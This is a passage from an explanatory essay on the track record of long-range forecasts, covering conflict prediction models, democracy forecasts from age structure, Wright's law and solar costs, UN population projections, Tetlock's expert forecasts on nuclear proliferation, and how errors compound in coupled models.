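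Before publishing, the team estimated the model on data up to 2000 and used it to predict conflict in 2007–2009. When they counted any risk above 30 percent as a prediction of conflict, the model correctly predicted 79 percent of conflicts and gave false alarms in 8.5 percent of peaceful cases.

### The first nine years

The same three researchers later scored the real forecasts for 2010 to 2018, a check most long-range forecasters have not made. *Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) summarizes the main results for newspaper readers.

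| Risk counted as a prediction | Conflicts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 30% | 0.6% |
| 30% or more | Nearly 70% | 3.5% |

These false alarm rates look far better than the Task Force's, but the two models predict different things. The Task Force counts only the start of a crisis, whereas Hegre's team counts every year of conflict, including years when a war is already under way. If the team's rates refer to peaceful country-years, as in the earlier test, and about 15 percent of countries are in conflict, then nearly four out of five of its warnings at the lower threshold came true.

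A simple baseline is therefore to predict that every country stays as it was in 2009. In the invented example with 2 percent onsets and 12 percent endings, that rule would catch about 58 percent of conflicts over the next nine years, with false alarms in 7 percent of peaceful cases. The real model did better on both counts. But the example treats all countries as equally prone to war, whereas in reality the same few, such as Somalia and Afghanistan, tend to stay at war or return to it. That makes the no-change rule harder to beat, so the model's real advantage is probably smaller than the comparison suggests.

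The successes that Nygård and colleagues mention include a conflict in Burkina Faso in 2015, which a no-change rule would have missed. They also include the end of the conflict in Sri Lanka, but this is a much weaker success because the government had defeated the Tamil Tigers in May 2009, before the forecast period began.

The model's worst misses were Libya and Syria, where wars began in 2011. The 2013 article had forecast a particularly strong decline in conflict in their region, western Asia and North Africa. *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* (Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk, 2021), a formal assessment of the forecasts, acknowledges that the model missed important regional shifts and reports that it did worse on minor conflicts than on major ones.

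Over the first fifteen years, the worldwide share of countries in conflict has also moved in the opposite direction from the forecast. In 2024 the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts wars worldwide, recorded 61 armed conflicts involving a state, the most since 1946. They took place in 36 countries, or roughly 18 percent of the total, and only a few were wars between states. A steady decline from 15 percent in 2009 to the forecast 7 percent in 2050 would have reached about 12 percent by 2024, so a forecast of no change would have been closer. The decline could still come by 2050, and the model has ranked individual countries fairly well.

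Nygård and colleagues say that the model can often predict that a war will occur, but not when. This helps explain why accuracy falls so slowly as forecasts look further ahead, both here and in the Task Force's four-year test. Poverty, population and ethnic divisions change little in a few years, so a list of high-risk countries stays useful for a long time. Such a list can't identify the year in which a war will start, even at short horizons, so longer horizons don't make forecasts of timing any worse.

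### Age structure and democracy

The demographer Richard Cincotta used even fewer indicators. In 2007 he and a colleague at the US National Intelligence Council set out to forecast which countries would gain or lose liberal democracy between 2010 and 2020. *Predicting the Rise and Demise of Liberal Democracy* (Cincotta, 2021) describes the method and scores the forecasts.

The theory is that a very young population needs jobs and schools faster than the state can provide them. As families get smaller, a country enters a period with many workers and few dependants. This period starts at a median age of about 26 and fades near 40. Parents can then save more and invest more in each child, political violence becomes less likely, and governments seem more legitimate. Between 1972 and 2010, countries in this period were the most likely to gain and keep the rating "Free" from Freedom House, an American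 organisation that grades political rights and civil liberties. Younger countries gained it less often and frequently lost it. Cincotta combined this pattern with UN population projections from 2006.

He expected at least one of five North African countries, and at least one of Ecuador, Colombia and Venezuela, to become Free. He also expected Benin, Ghana and Mali, which were rated Free but had very young populations, to lose that rating.

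| Forecast for 2010–2020 | Result |
|---|---|
| A Free country in coastal North Africa | Right: Tunisia, from 2014 |
| A Free country in north-western South America | Wrong: none, and Venezuela fell to Not Free |
| Mali loses the rating | Right: coup in 2012 |
| Benin loses the rating | Right: by 2019 |
| Ghana loses the rating | Wrong |

That is three correct forecasts out of five, one more than a forecast of no change would have got. The forecast of a democratic success in North Africa is still impressive, since most regional experts had dismissed the idea. Few expected Mali's democracy to fall either. But predicting that at least one country in a group will succeed is easier than naming the country. If each of five countries has an independent 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 percent. Tunisia's democratic success was also brief. Its president dismissed the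 government in July 2021, and Freedom House lowered the country to Partly Free in its next report.

Cincotta admits that he expected too much liberalisation, partly because the population projections were wrong. Egypt's birth rate fell less than even the UN's high-fertility variant had assumed, so the country stayed young and did not reach the window on time. A statistical model that fits past data perfectly can still forecast badly if the projections it uses are wrong.

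The other reason is harder to fix, because it concerns the theory. Age structure was fairly good for identifying fragile democracies with young populations, but it gave little warning that those with older populations would decline. Ten countries that had already left the youngest phase lost their Free rating during the decade, including Hungary, Serbia, Mexico, Indonesia and India. Among countries with more than five million people, only Tunisia gained the rating and still had it at the end of 2020.

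### New wars and old ones

Hegre's later project, the Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), forecasts political violence month by month, up to three years ahead. It began publishing forecasts for Africa in 2018. Hegre et al. (2020) scored the first eighteen months of forecasts and found that the system did well compared with its own earlier test forecasts for 2015–17.

They then correctly forecast near-constant conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo until the end of 2022. They also saw some signs of lower risk in Mozambique, but Islamist insurgents there captured the port of Mocímboa da Praia in August 2020 and attacked the town of Palma in March 2021. The forecasts were right about wars that continued, such as Somalia's, but missed the sharp escalation in Mozambique, which is the kind of change early warning is supposed to catch.

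The ViEWS team held a competition in which researchers had to forecast the *change* in the number of deaths. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* explains that models had become much better at predicting that wars or peace would continue, but that even sophisticated ones were still poor at predicting changes. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) report that most of the competing models did worse on common measures of error than a rule that always predicted no change, and that the models were particularly weak at predicting outbreaks in previously peaceful places.

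The models' poor results are partly due to how forecasts are scored. Nobody dies in a conflict of this type in 87 percent of country-months, and the figure rises to 99 percent for small areas of about 55 by 55 kilometres. A model that raises its forecast for a tense but quiet country will therefore look wrong nearly every month, even if its warning is sensible. Forecasting zero deaths is usually the safest way to get a good score, but it doesn't help anyone prevent conflict.

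Entrants in the second competition had to give a range of possible outcomes with probabilities. Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts, including a main set for July 2024 to June 2025 that used data only up to April 2024. The inputs ranged from each country's history of violence to topics drawn from newspaper articles, which might reveal rising tension before anyone is killed. The 2025 article describes the entries and how a committee would judge them, but does not report their scores.

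*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), a paper on machine-learning forecasts of conflict, also argues for forecasting probabilities, because a single number shows only the most likely outcome, not how reliable that prediction is. For example, one forecast might give a 99 percent chance of no deaths and a 1 percent chance of 120, while another gives a 40 percent chance of none and a 60 percent chance of two. Both average 1.2 deaths, but only the first should lead an aid agency to check its emergency supplies.

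## Trend extrapolation and expert judgement over decades

Forecasters can also work without a model of causes, by extending a trend or asking experts. Extending a trend failed badly with the 1960 doomsday equation, but it has worked much better for the cost of some technologies.

### Costs that fall with practice

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the more aeroplanes a factory had built, the less labour each new one took. Under *Wright's law*, the general version of this observation, the cost per unit falls by the same percentage each time cumulative output (the total produced so far) doubles.

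cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^(−b)

share saved per doubling = 1 − 2^(−b)

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that energy from solar panels grew by 44 percent a year for thirty years, while its cost fell by roughly 10 percent a year. If cumulative output also grew by 44 percent a year, it doubled every 1.9 years. Cost then fell by 18 percent with each doubling (0.9^1.9 = 0.82), which makes b about 0.29.

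| Cumulative output | Cost | Years needed at 44% growth | Years needed at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 82 | 1.9 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 67 | 3.8 | 14.5 |
| 8 | 55 | 5.7 | 21.8 |
| 16 | 45 | 7.6 | 29.1 |

The main rival to Wright's law is a generalised form of *Moore's law*, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of output. As long as output grows at a steady rate, the two laws give the same forecast. If output growth in this example slowed to 10 percent a year, cost would fall by less than 3 percent a year under Wright's law but still by 10 percent under Moore's.

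Past data rarely show whether Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, forecasts better than Moore's law, which ties it to time. Production of successful technologies often grows exponentially for decades, and the two laws then make similar predictions. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. Way and colleagues prefer it because more effort should bring more progress, though they concede that experience doesn't lower costs itself but accompanies things that do, such as research. Cheaper solar panels also sell better, so the correlation may partly reflect the effect of cost on output. The direction of causation matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to subsidise solar power, but less to someone who only wants to know the price in ten years.

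### A margin of error that held

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts should be. They treated each year's change in cost as an average trend plus a random shock, and tested this on past data for 53 technologies. If shocks in different years are unrelated, the error (on a logarithmic scale) has this variance:

variance = σ² × (h + h²/m)

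Here σ is the typical size of a shock, h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term grows because shocks accumulate. The second grows faster because any error in the estimated trend is repeated every year. With ten years of data and shocks of about 10 percent, a forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.6 after ten years and 2.2 after twenty.

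Researchers tested error bands of this kind on out-of-sample forecasts made from many past dates, up to twenty years ahead. Way and colleagues report that in roughly 6,000 such forecasts for 50 technologies, the actual errors closely matched the expected ones. The ranges around DICE's growth forecasts usually failed a similar test.

There is less independent evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because forecasts for the same technology from neighbouring years overlap. Way and colleagues also used the real figures for later production when they tested Wright's law on solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers. A forecaster in 2000 would have had to guess how many solar panels people would buy by 2020.

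A forecaster also has to know which technologies will improve at all. According to Way and colleagues, the inflation-adjusted cost of the vast majority has stayed roughly flat. Nuclear power has become more expensive, and carbon capture has not become cheaper in fifty years of commercial use. Solar panels, by contrast, have a long record of steady improvement, so the method works best for technologies that already have such a record.

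### The fall in solar costs that the models missed

Way and colleagues compared actual solar costs with 2,905 projections by nine teams using integrated assessment models. The projections covered the cost of building solar plants from 2010 to 2020.

| 2010 to 2020 | Yearly fall in cost | Cost in 2020, if 2010 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77 |
| Most optimistic projections | Under 6% | More than 54 |
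| Long-run solar trend | About 10% | 35 |
| Actual | 15% | 20 |

The trend was also too cautious, but by much less. The table slightly overstates its accuracy, because the long-run average includes the 2010s. A forecast published in 2010 using Wright's law is a fairer test. Way and colleagues say it came far closer to solar costs in 2020 than any projection from the models or the International Energy Agency at the time.

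Many of these models do contain Wright's law, so panels become cheaper as more are built. They also let cost determine how much solar power people build, which creates a feedback loop. In a model where future prices are known in advance, this loop would lead to solar plants being built implausibly fast. Modellers therefore limited how quickly solar could spread and set floors below which its cost could not fall. Real costs fell below several of those floors. Each limit may have looked prudent at the time, but they all pushed the forecasts towards less solar power.

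Projected solar costs were too high even in the scenarios with the strictest climate policies and fastest technical progress. Modellers can reply that these were projections under stated assumptions, but choosing a more favourable scenario would not have corrected the error. Way and colleagues acknowledge that the models did better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels.

Solar costs have kept falling since. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of building a large solar plant at $883 per kilowatt in 2020 and $691 in 2024, a fall of about 10 percent a year after inflation, which is close to the long-run trend. Installed capacity nearly tripled over those four years. Under Wright's law, with costs falling 18 percent for each doubling of capacity, that growth implies a total fall of about a quarter, but costs fell by about a third after inflation.

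Panel prices are a less reliable guide. Chinese manufacturers built far more factories than the market needed, and by 2024 panels sold for around ten US cents a watt, often at a loss. China ended its tax rebate on exported panels in April 2026, which pushes up prices abroad without changing what panels cost to make.

The next ten years could finally show which of the two laws forecasts better. If yearly installations level off near their present rate, total capacity will roughly triple by 2036. Wright's law then implies that costs will fall by about another quarter, while a continued decline of 10 percent a year would cut them by about two thirds.

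### Counting people who are already born

The United Nations projects population by extrapolating birth rates, death rates and migration. Its demographers divide each country's people by age and sex, then move each group forward in time, subtracting deaths and adding births and migrants. Most of the adults of 2046 are already alive, so projecting their number requires no forecast of births.

In 1958 the UN projected a world population of 6.28 billion for 2000. The US National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) put this 3.6 percent too high, based on the population estimate available at the time. Later estimates put the 2000 population at about 6.16 billion, which makes the projection 2 percent too high. Constant growth at the rate the doomsday equation gives for 1960 would put the 2000 population 12 percent too low.

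The UN's 1968 projection was the least accurate that the National Research Council examined. It was 7 percent too high by the old estimate of the population in 2000 and about 5 percent too high by the newer one, so it did no better than adding 76 million people a year from 1970. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) found that most revisions since 1968 came within 1 to 2 percent of later estimates for 1970 to 2020. It also found that projections from the 1950s often missed by more than 10 percent, so the 1958 projection was unusually accurate for its decade.

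Forecasts for single countries were much worse. The National Research Council found an average error of 4.8 percent after five years and 17 percent after thirty, counting misses in either direction. Projections 25 years ahead for the Middle East and North Africa were off by nearly 25 percent, partly because labour migrants and refugees moved in unexpected numbers. The UN correctly forecast the direction of net migration in only 60 percent of cases.

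Much of this error cancels out in world totals, because migrants who leave one country arrive in another and overestimates for some countries offset underestimates for others. Demographers also did better on the largest countries, which hold most of the world's people. After twenty years, the average error was 4 percent for countries with more than 100 million people and 19 percent for those with under a million.

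Errors in different age groups also cancel out in the total. For Europe and North America, 15-year projections had 12 percent too many children under five and 12 percent too few people over eighty, because birth rates fell faster and people lived longer than the UN expected. A government that relied on the projections by age could have built too many schools and saved too little for pensions, even if the total was about right.

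### Falling fertility tests the projections

Our World in Data describes how quickly the UN's population projections for the end of the century changed between 2019 and 2022. *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024), a UN press release published by Scoop, gives the figures from the next revision.

| Projection | Highest population | When |
|---|---|---|
| UN, 2019 | 10.9 billion by 2100 | Still growing in 2100 |
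| UN, 2022 | 10.4 billion | Mid-2080s |
| UN, 2024 | 10.3 billion | Mid-2080s |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | 9 billion | 2056 |

The last row comes from *Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026), the newest challenge to the UN. A Chinese news report on the paper, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026), gives the date and size of the peak. According to the report, the long-term trend in fertility was still downward in 219 countries and territories, and none showed clear signs of levelling off.

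Over ten years, the UN raised its estimate of the probability that world population will peak this century from 30 to 80 percent, according to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*. New evidence can justify a change like that, but a forecaster whose revisions keep going in the same direction is probably reacting too slowly. Anyone who expects the next revision to go the same way should already have included it in the current forecast.

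The errors have gone in both directions. The Population Reference Bureau notes that the UN raised its 2010 population estimates for more than half the countries in Africa between its 2010 and 2012 revisions. The Bureau also says that in many countries that invested too little, fertility has fallen more slowly than the UN assumed. World fertility is now within a few hundredths of a child per woman of replacement level, and some poor countries do not register births well enough to show whether it is above or below.

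The dispute is mainly about when fertility will stop falling. The UN assumes that it will level off or recover slightly in countries where it is already very low. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, attributes the decline to modern life, which makes it easier to have no children and harder to have a third. If so, there is little reason to expect a recovery soon. But this is also an extrapolation, and it could fail if people's habits changed.

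Buchholz (2026), in *Global population growth is slowing*, reports that the UN expects 10 billion people in 2061. Reaching that from today's 8.3 billion requires average growth of about 49 million a year, while a peak of 9 billion in 2056 requires only about 23 million. Population is now growing by roughly 70 million a year, so growth must slow on both paths. Total population will be nearly the same on either path for several years, but the number of births will differ sooner.

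### Experts on bombs and borders

Forecasters have no long, smooth data series from which to extrapolate the spread of nuclear weapons. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock still asked experts to forecast it, as a small side exercise in a study of much shorter-range forecasts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers once 25 years had passed.

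Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Four of the 1988 group and eleven of the 1997 group counted as proliferation experts, and nine as experts on borders. Participants spent roughly a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percent.

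The *Brier score* measures the error of a probability forecast. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Always "no change" | Always the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
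| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 10 and 25 years, both groups beat the base rate on both subjects. This is a respectable result, because the base rate is the share of cases in which the event happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

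The experts were clearly better than non-experts at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72 percent to countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9 percent to those that did not, while non-experts gave 52 and 13 percent. The experts were also less alarmist. When they put a risk above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-experts.

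The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and the first two tested their bombs in the same month. Tetlock and colleagues' statistical test treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, but the experts' advantage depends heavily on these three countries.

A crude rule also does almost as well as the experts over the longest period. Tetlock and colleagues name North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya as examples of countries with active weapons programmes. Giving each of these a 50 percent chance in 1997, and every other country none, scores 0.06 over 25 years, compared with 0.05 for the experts across both surveys. Over ten years the rule still scores 0.06 but the experts score 0.03, so they seem to have known something about timing that the rule leaves out. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that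 a few questions about a country's programme, its enemies and its allies could reproduce most expert forecasts.

Expertise did not improve forecasts of border changes. Perhaps this is because a secession can depend on a sudden war or the fall of a government, whereas building a nuclear weapon takes years of work that outsiders can partly observe. In Tetlock's earlier work on forecasts of up to five years, specialists also struggled to beat non-specialists in their own fields, and had trouble beating base rates on changes in leadership, policy and economic indicators.

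### Forecasts that nobody can score

Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they admit that the samples were small and the period fairly calm. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, still credits them with scoring a whole set of forecasts rather than one famous success or failure. Hardly anyone else has done this over such long periods.

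In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser searched on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes long-range forecasts about its grants, for studies of how accurate such forecasts are. His review, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, found little to learn from. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and there was usually no baseline to compare their forecasts with. As far as he could tell, the people who ran the best-known forecasting exercises had never gone back to check their accuracy.

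Some old forecasts are easy to score because they gave numbers. One from 1972 put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000, about 10 too high. One from 1980 put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, 3 percent too high. Vaguer forecasts could pass or fail depending on how strictly they are judged. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and another was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000.

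Selecting only the precise forecasts does not solve the problem, because people tend to be precise about things that someone already measures, such as population, and these are also the things with trends to extrapolate. A good average score for precise forecasts may therefore be weak evidence of accuracy on harder subjects. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts and decided that it could not support any major conclusion either. He later added Tetlock and colleagues' article to his review as further evidence. They thank him in the article for his "prodding", and his foundation helped pay for their analysis.

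### Turning points

Extrapolation works when a series is long and steady and whatever drives it keeps operating, but the series doesn't show when that driver will stop. One 1967 forecast in Muehlhauser's review was that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. These figures must refer to nuclear power, because they are too low for total capacity. In 2000 the European Union had about a third of the forecast amount, even though it included more countries.

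Way and colleagues note that solar and wind power have recently grown about as fast as nuclear power did in the 1970s. They don't expect solar and wind to stall as nuclear power did, because solar and wind have kept getting cheaper and nuclear power did not. This is a good argument, but it depends on knowing why nuclear power stalled, which forecasters in 1967 could not have learned from a curve of installed capacity.

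A flat trend can mislead in the same way. Way and colleagues say that mineral prices have stayed roughly constant for more than a century, as better technology made up for poorer deposits. This is evidence against forecasts of steadily rising prices, but not against World3, in which extraction costs also stay low until 40 percent of resources are gone.

Experts do best on slow changes whose frequency they roughly know. Tetlock asked about borders only in 1997, six years after the Soviet Union had broken up into fifteen countries. If he had asked in 1988, the scores would have included that break-up and Yugoslavia's, and might well have been much worse. Even in the calmer period after 1997, forecasters on average underestimated the probability of border changes.

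They also tended to adjust too little for time. If the risk of an event is 10 percent in five years and stays constant, it is 41 percent in 25 years:

1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41

Most people who started from 10 percent or more gave long-range answers below what this formula implies. Proliferation experts came closest to it.

Scoring rules can hide this weakness for decades. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 percent on average, and the non-experts put it at 13 percent. No war came, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out, their average Brier score would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-experts. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such risks, because it penalizes forecasters far more heavily for calling a catastrophe nearly impossible if it then happens. Both groups put the risk of nuclear war over the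 hundred years to 2097 at about 40 percent, so the experts' better record so far gives no reason to revise that figure.

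## How errors grow when domains are coupled

A trend-line forecast can fail because the slope is wrong or because the trend ends sooner or later than expected. Coupled-system models can fail in more ways because each part takes its inputs from the others. An error in one part spreads to the rest, and feedback loops can amplify it.

### Small errors in growth

Suppose a forecast puts economic growth one percentage point a year too high. The forecast is about 10 percent too high after ten years, 28 percent after 25 and 64 percent after 50:

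1.01^50 = 1.64

Random errors add up much more slowly. If the forecast is typically off by one percentage point each year, but is too low as often as too high, most of the errors cancel. After 50 years the total is typically off by about 7 percent, because the accumulated error grows with the square root of time (√50 ≈ 7).

A steady error is also hard to notice early. If growth normally varies by two points from year to year, a ten-year average is uncertain by about 0.6 points (2/√10). A forecaster who checks after a decade could mistake a one-point bias for chance variation.

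When a model multiplies its parts, as in the Kaya identity, their biases multiply too. If population and income per person each grow one percentage point a year too fast in the model, its figure for total output after 50 years will be about 2.7 times the true one. Biases in opposite directions can cancel, as some did in the emissions scenarios.

### When an effect feeds back on itself

Suppose a new factory creates 100 jobs. Its workers' spending creates 50 more, the spending of those 50 creates another 25, and so on. Each round is half the size of the one before, so the loop strength, f, is 0.5. The rounds add up to 200 jobs:

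total response = first effect × (1 + f + f² + …) = first effect / (1 − f)

The same small error in f matters much more when the loop is strong.

| True f | Multiplier | Multiplier if f is set 0.1 too high | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 5% |
| 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 100% |

In the top row, the loop opposes the original change, as when a higher copper price reduces demand for copper. Such loops shrink errors, so coupling doesn't always make a forecast worse. But leaving out an opposing loop can make a forecast much worse. If a reinforcing loop of 0.8 and an opposing loop of −0.3 act together, f is 0.5 and the multiplier is 2. A model without the opposing loop would give a multiplier of 5.

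In *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, Roe and Baker (2007) applied this formula to climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Without feedbacks, that warming would be about 1.2 °C. The usual range at the time, 2 to 4.5 °C, implies an f between 0.41 and 0.73. Raising f changes the warming more than lowering it by the same amount. If f is 0.65, the warming is 3.4 °C, but it falls to 2.5 °C if f is 0.13 lower and rises to 5.5 °C if f is 0.13 higher. This asymmetry gives estimates of climate sensitivity a long tail of high values. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, pointed out that papers from the 1980s had shown essentially the same thing.

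Roe and Baker also concluded, more controversially, that better knowledge of the feedbacks would hardly narrow the range. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, accepted the amplification but rejected this conclusion. Roe and Baker had looked at the chance of warming between 4.5 and 8 °C, which stays near 20 percent over a wide range of uncertainty about f. But by ordinary measures of spread, halving the uncertainty in f roughly halves the uncertainty in the warming. In the example above, halving the error in f from ±0.13 to ±0.065 shrinks the range from 2.5–5.5 °C to 2.9–4.2 °C.

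A second dispute concerned the formula. Zaliapin and Ghil (2011), in *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"*, argued that the long tail depends on assuming that f stays constant as the planet warms and that errors in f are large and symmetrical. Roe and Baker (2011), in *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, checked the first assumption against published climate models and found that f changed far too little with temperature to remove the tail.

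In 2007 Roe and Baker correctly predicted that the range for climate sensitivity in the next IPCC report would not be very different. A 2020 assessment then cut the IPCC's range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C roughly in half by combining evidence about clouds and other processes, recent warming and ancient climates (Sherwood and Forest, 2024, *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*). The IPCC adopted a range of 2.5 to 4 °C in 2021, which *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) still calls a large uncertainty. Lewis (2025), in *Comment on "Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?"*, defends a lower and narrower estimate. So Hannart and colleagues were right that the range could narrow, though it took more than a decade and several independent kinds of evidence.

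Models of society rarely have such evidence. For example, nobody has measured how strongly political unrest reduces investment, and how strongly lower investment adds to unrest, nearly as precisely as scientists have measured the climate feedbacks. The formula also assumes that f stays constant and that the response has time to settle. Societies often meet neither condition, so the formula explains why errors grow but is poorly suited to calculating their size.

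### One past, several futures

Modellers usually choose uncertain settings by calibration, but the past may not determine them. Beven (2006), in *A Manifesto for the Equifinality Thesis*, uses the word *equifinality* for the situation in which several models, or several sets of settings, describe the same data acceptably. He works on models of rivers and rainfall, but one stock is enough to show the problem:

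yearly growth = r × stock × (1 − stock / ceiling)

The stock grows at close to rate r while it is small and levels off as it approaches the ceiling. In set A, r is 5 percent and the ceiling is 500. In set B, r is 4.8 percent and the ceiling is 1,500. The stock starts at 10 in both sets.

| Year | Set A | Set B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26.3 | 25.8 | −2% |
| 40 | 65.5 | 65.7 | 0% |
| 60 | 145 | 160 | +10% |
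| 80 | 264 | 357 | +35% |
| 100 | 376 | 674 | +79% |

For forty years the results from the two settings always differ by less than 2 percent, which is less than the error in many historical statistics, even though one ceiling is three times the other. Set B's slightly slower growth offsets its higher ceiling, so the modeller can't use the data to distinguish the two settings. If the modeller had measured r independently, the same forty years of data would narrow the range of plausible ceilings much further.

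The yearly increase in set A peaks in about year 78. Until a curve of this kind passes its turning point, the data contain little information about where it will level off. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found this in real data from the 2015 and 2016 Zika outbreaks in Brazil, where its estimate of the epidemic's final size stabilized only once the data ran slightly past the turning point.

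Forecasts can remain uncertain even with perfect data. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a small epidemic model to Spain's Covid-19 figures up to 29 March 2020. Some of the parameter values that fitted those figures led to a peak, while others led to continued exponential growth. The researchers then used the model to generate error-free data and fitted it to the growth phase of that data. The forecasts still varied widely, and adding more data did not always narrow the range.

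Coupled models have more settings that can compensate for one another. Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025), in *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, simulated decades of future measurements to see how quickly scientists could learn the climate sensitivity. Thirty more years of data cut the uncertainty by 42 percent if the true value was 3 °C, but if it was about 5 °C, which is more dangerous, the estimate was still 16 percent off in 2100. In that case the fitted model overestimated both the heating from carbon dioxide and the planet's ability to shed heat, and the two errors partly hid each other.

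Even so, this model rests on physics that scientists know well, unlike the Nebel recalibration of World3.

### What a good fit can confirm

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true. A wrong model can match the data because two of its errors cancel. They compare treating such a match as proof to a mistake in logic. Someone who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper," may also stay home for another reason, so finding that person at home does not show that it is raining.

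Oreskes and colleagues also object to the common practice of calibrating a model on one part of the data and "verifying" it on the rest. The model usually fits the rest poorly, so the modellers adjust the settings again and, like some energy modellers, no longer have an out-of-sample test. Even a model that matches the past without this adjustment may forecast badly, since an input error too small to notice over the historical period can grow large over a longer one. They cite a review of five groundwater models that researchers had checked years later. None had predicted the future accurately, some because their structure was wrong and others because they missed later changes in conditions.

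Taken strictly, the argument about proof applies to every scientific theory, including those that engineers safely rely on. The more useful part is that confirmation comes in degrees, and grows with the number and variety of successful tests. A single success also counts for more when the test is a discriminating one. Suppose two models seem equally likely at first, and the true one would match the data 90 percent of the time. If its rival would match 80 percent of the time, a match raises the first model's probability only from 50 to 53 percent:

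0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53

If the rival would match only 10 percent of the time, the same match raises the model's probability to 90 percent. Sets A and B would both pass any reasonable test in the first forty years, so a pass would give little reason to prefer either set.

### People respond

Planets don't read forecasts, but people do. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship in past data may break down when a government uses it to set policy, because people change their behaviour. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*, and their standard example is the link between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment actually works like this, in percent:

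unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

If people have always expected 2 percent inflation, a simpler rule, unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation, may fit the data perfectly. It implies that raising inflation to 6 percent would lower unemployment to 3 percent, and at first it does. Then workers and firms come to expect 6 percent inflation and build it into wages and prices, and unemployment returns to 5 percent while inflation stays at 6 percent.

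Lucas's remedy was to model people's goals and constraints, which should change less than their habits when policy changes. That helps if the modeller knows what those goals are and how people form their expectations. Goals can also change over several decades, as desired family size did.

A forecast can itself change people's behaviour. Suppose a bank keeps 10 percent of its deposits in cash. If a prediction that it will fail leads customers to withdraw 15 percent, the bank runs out of cash and may have to sell assets at a loss. The prediction has then fulfilled itself, although the bank was sound when the forecaster made it.

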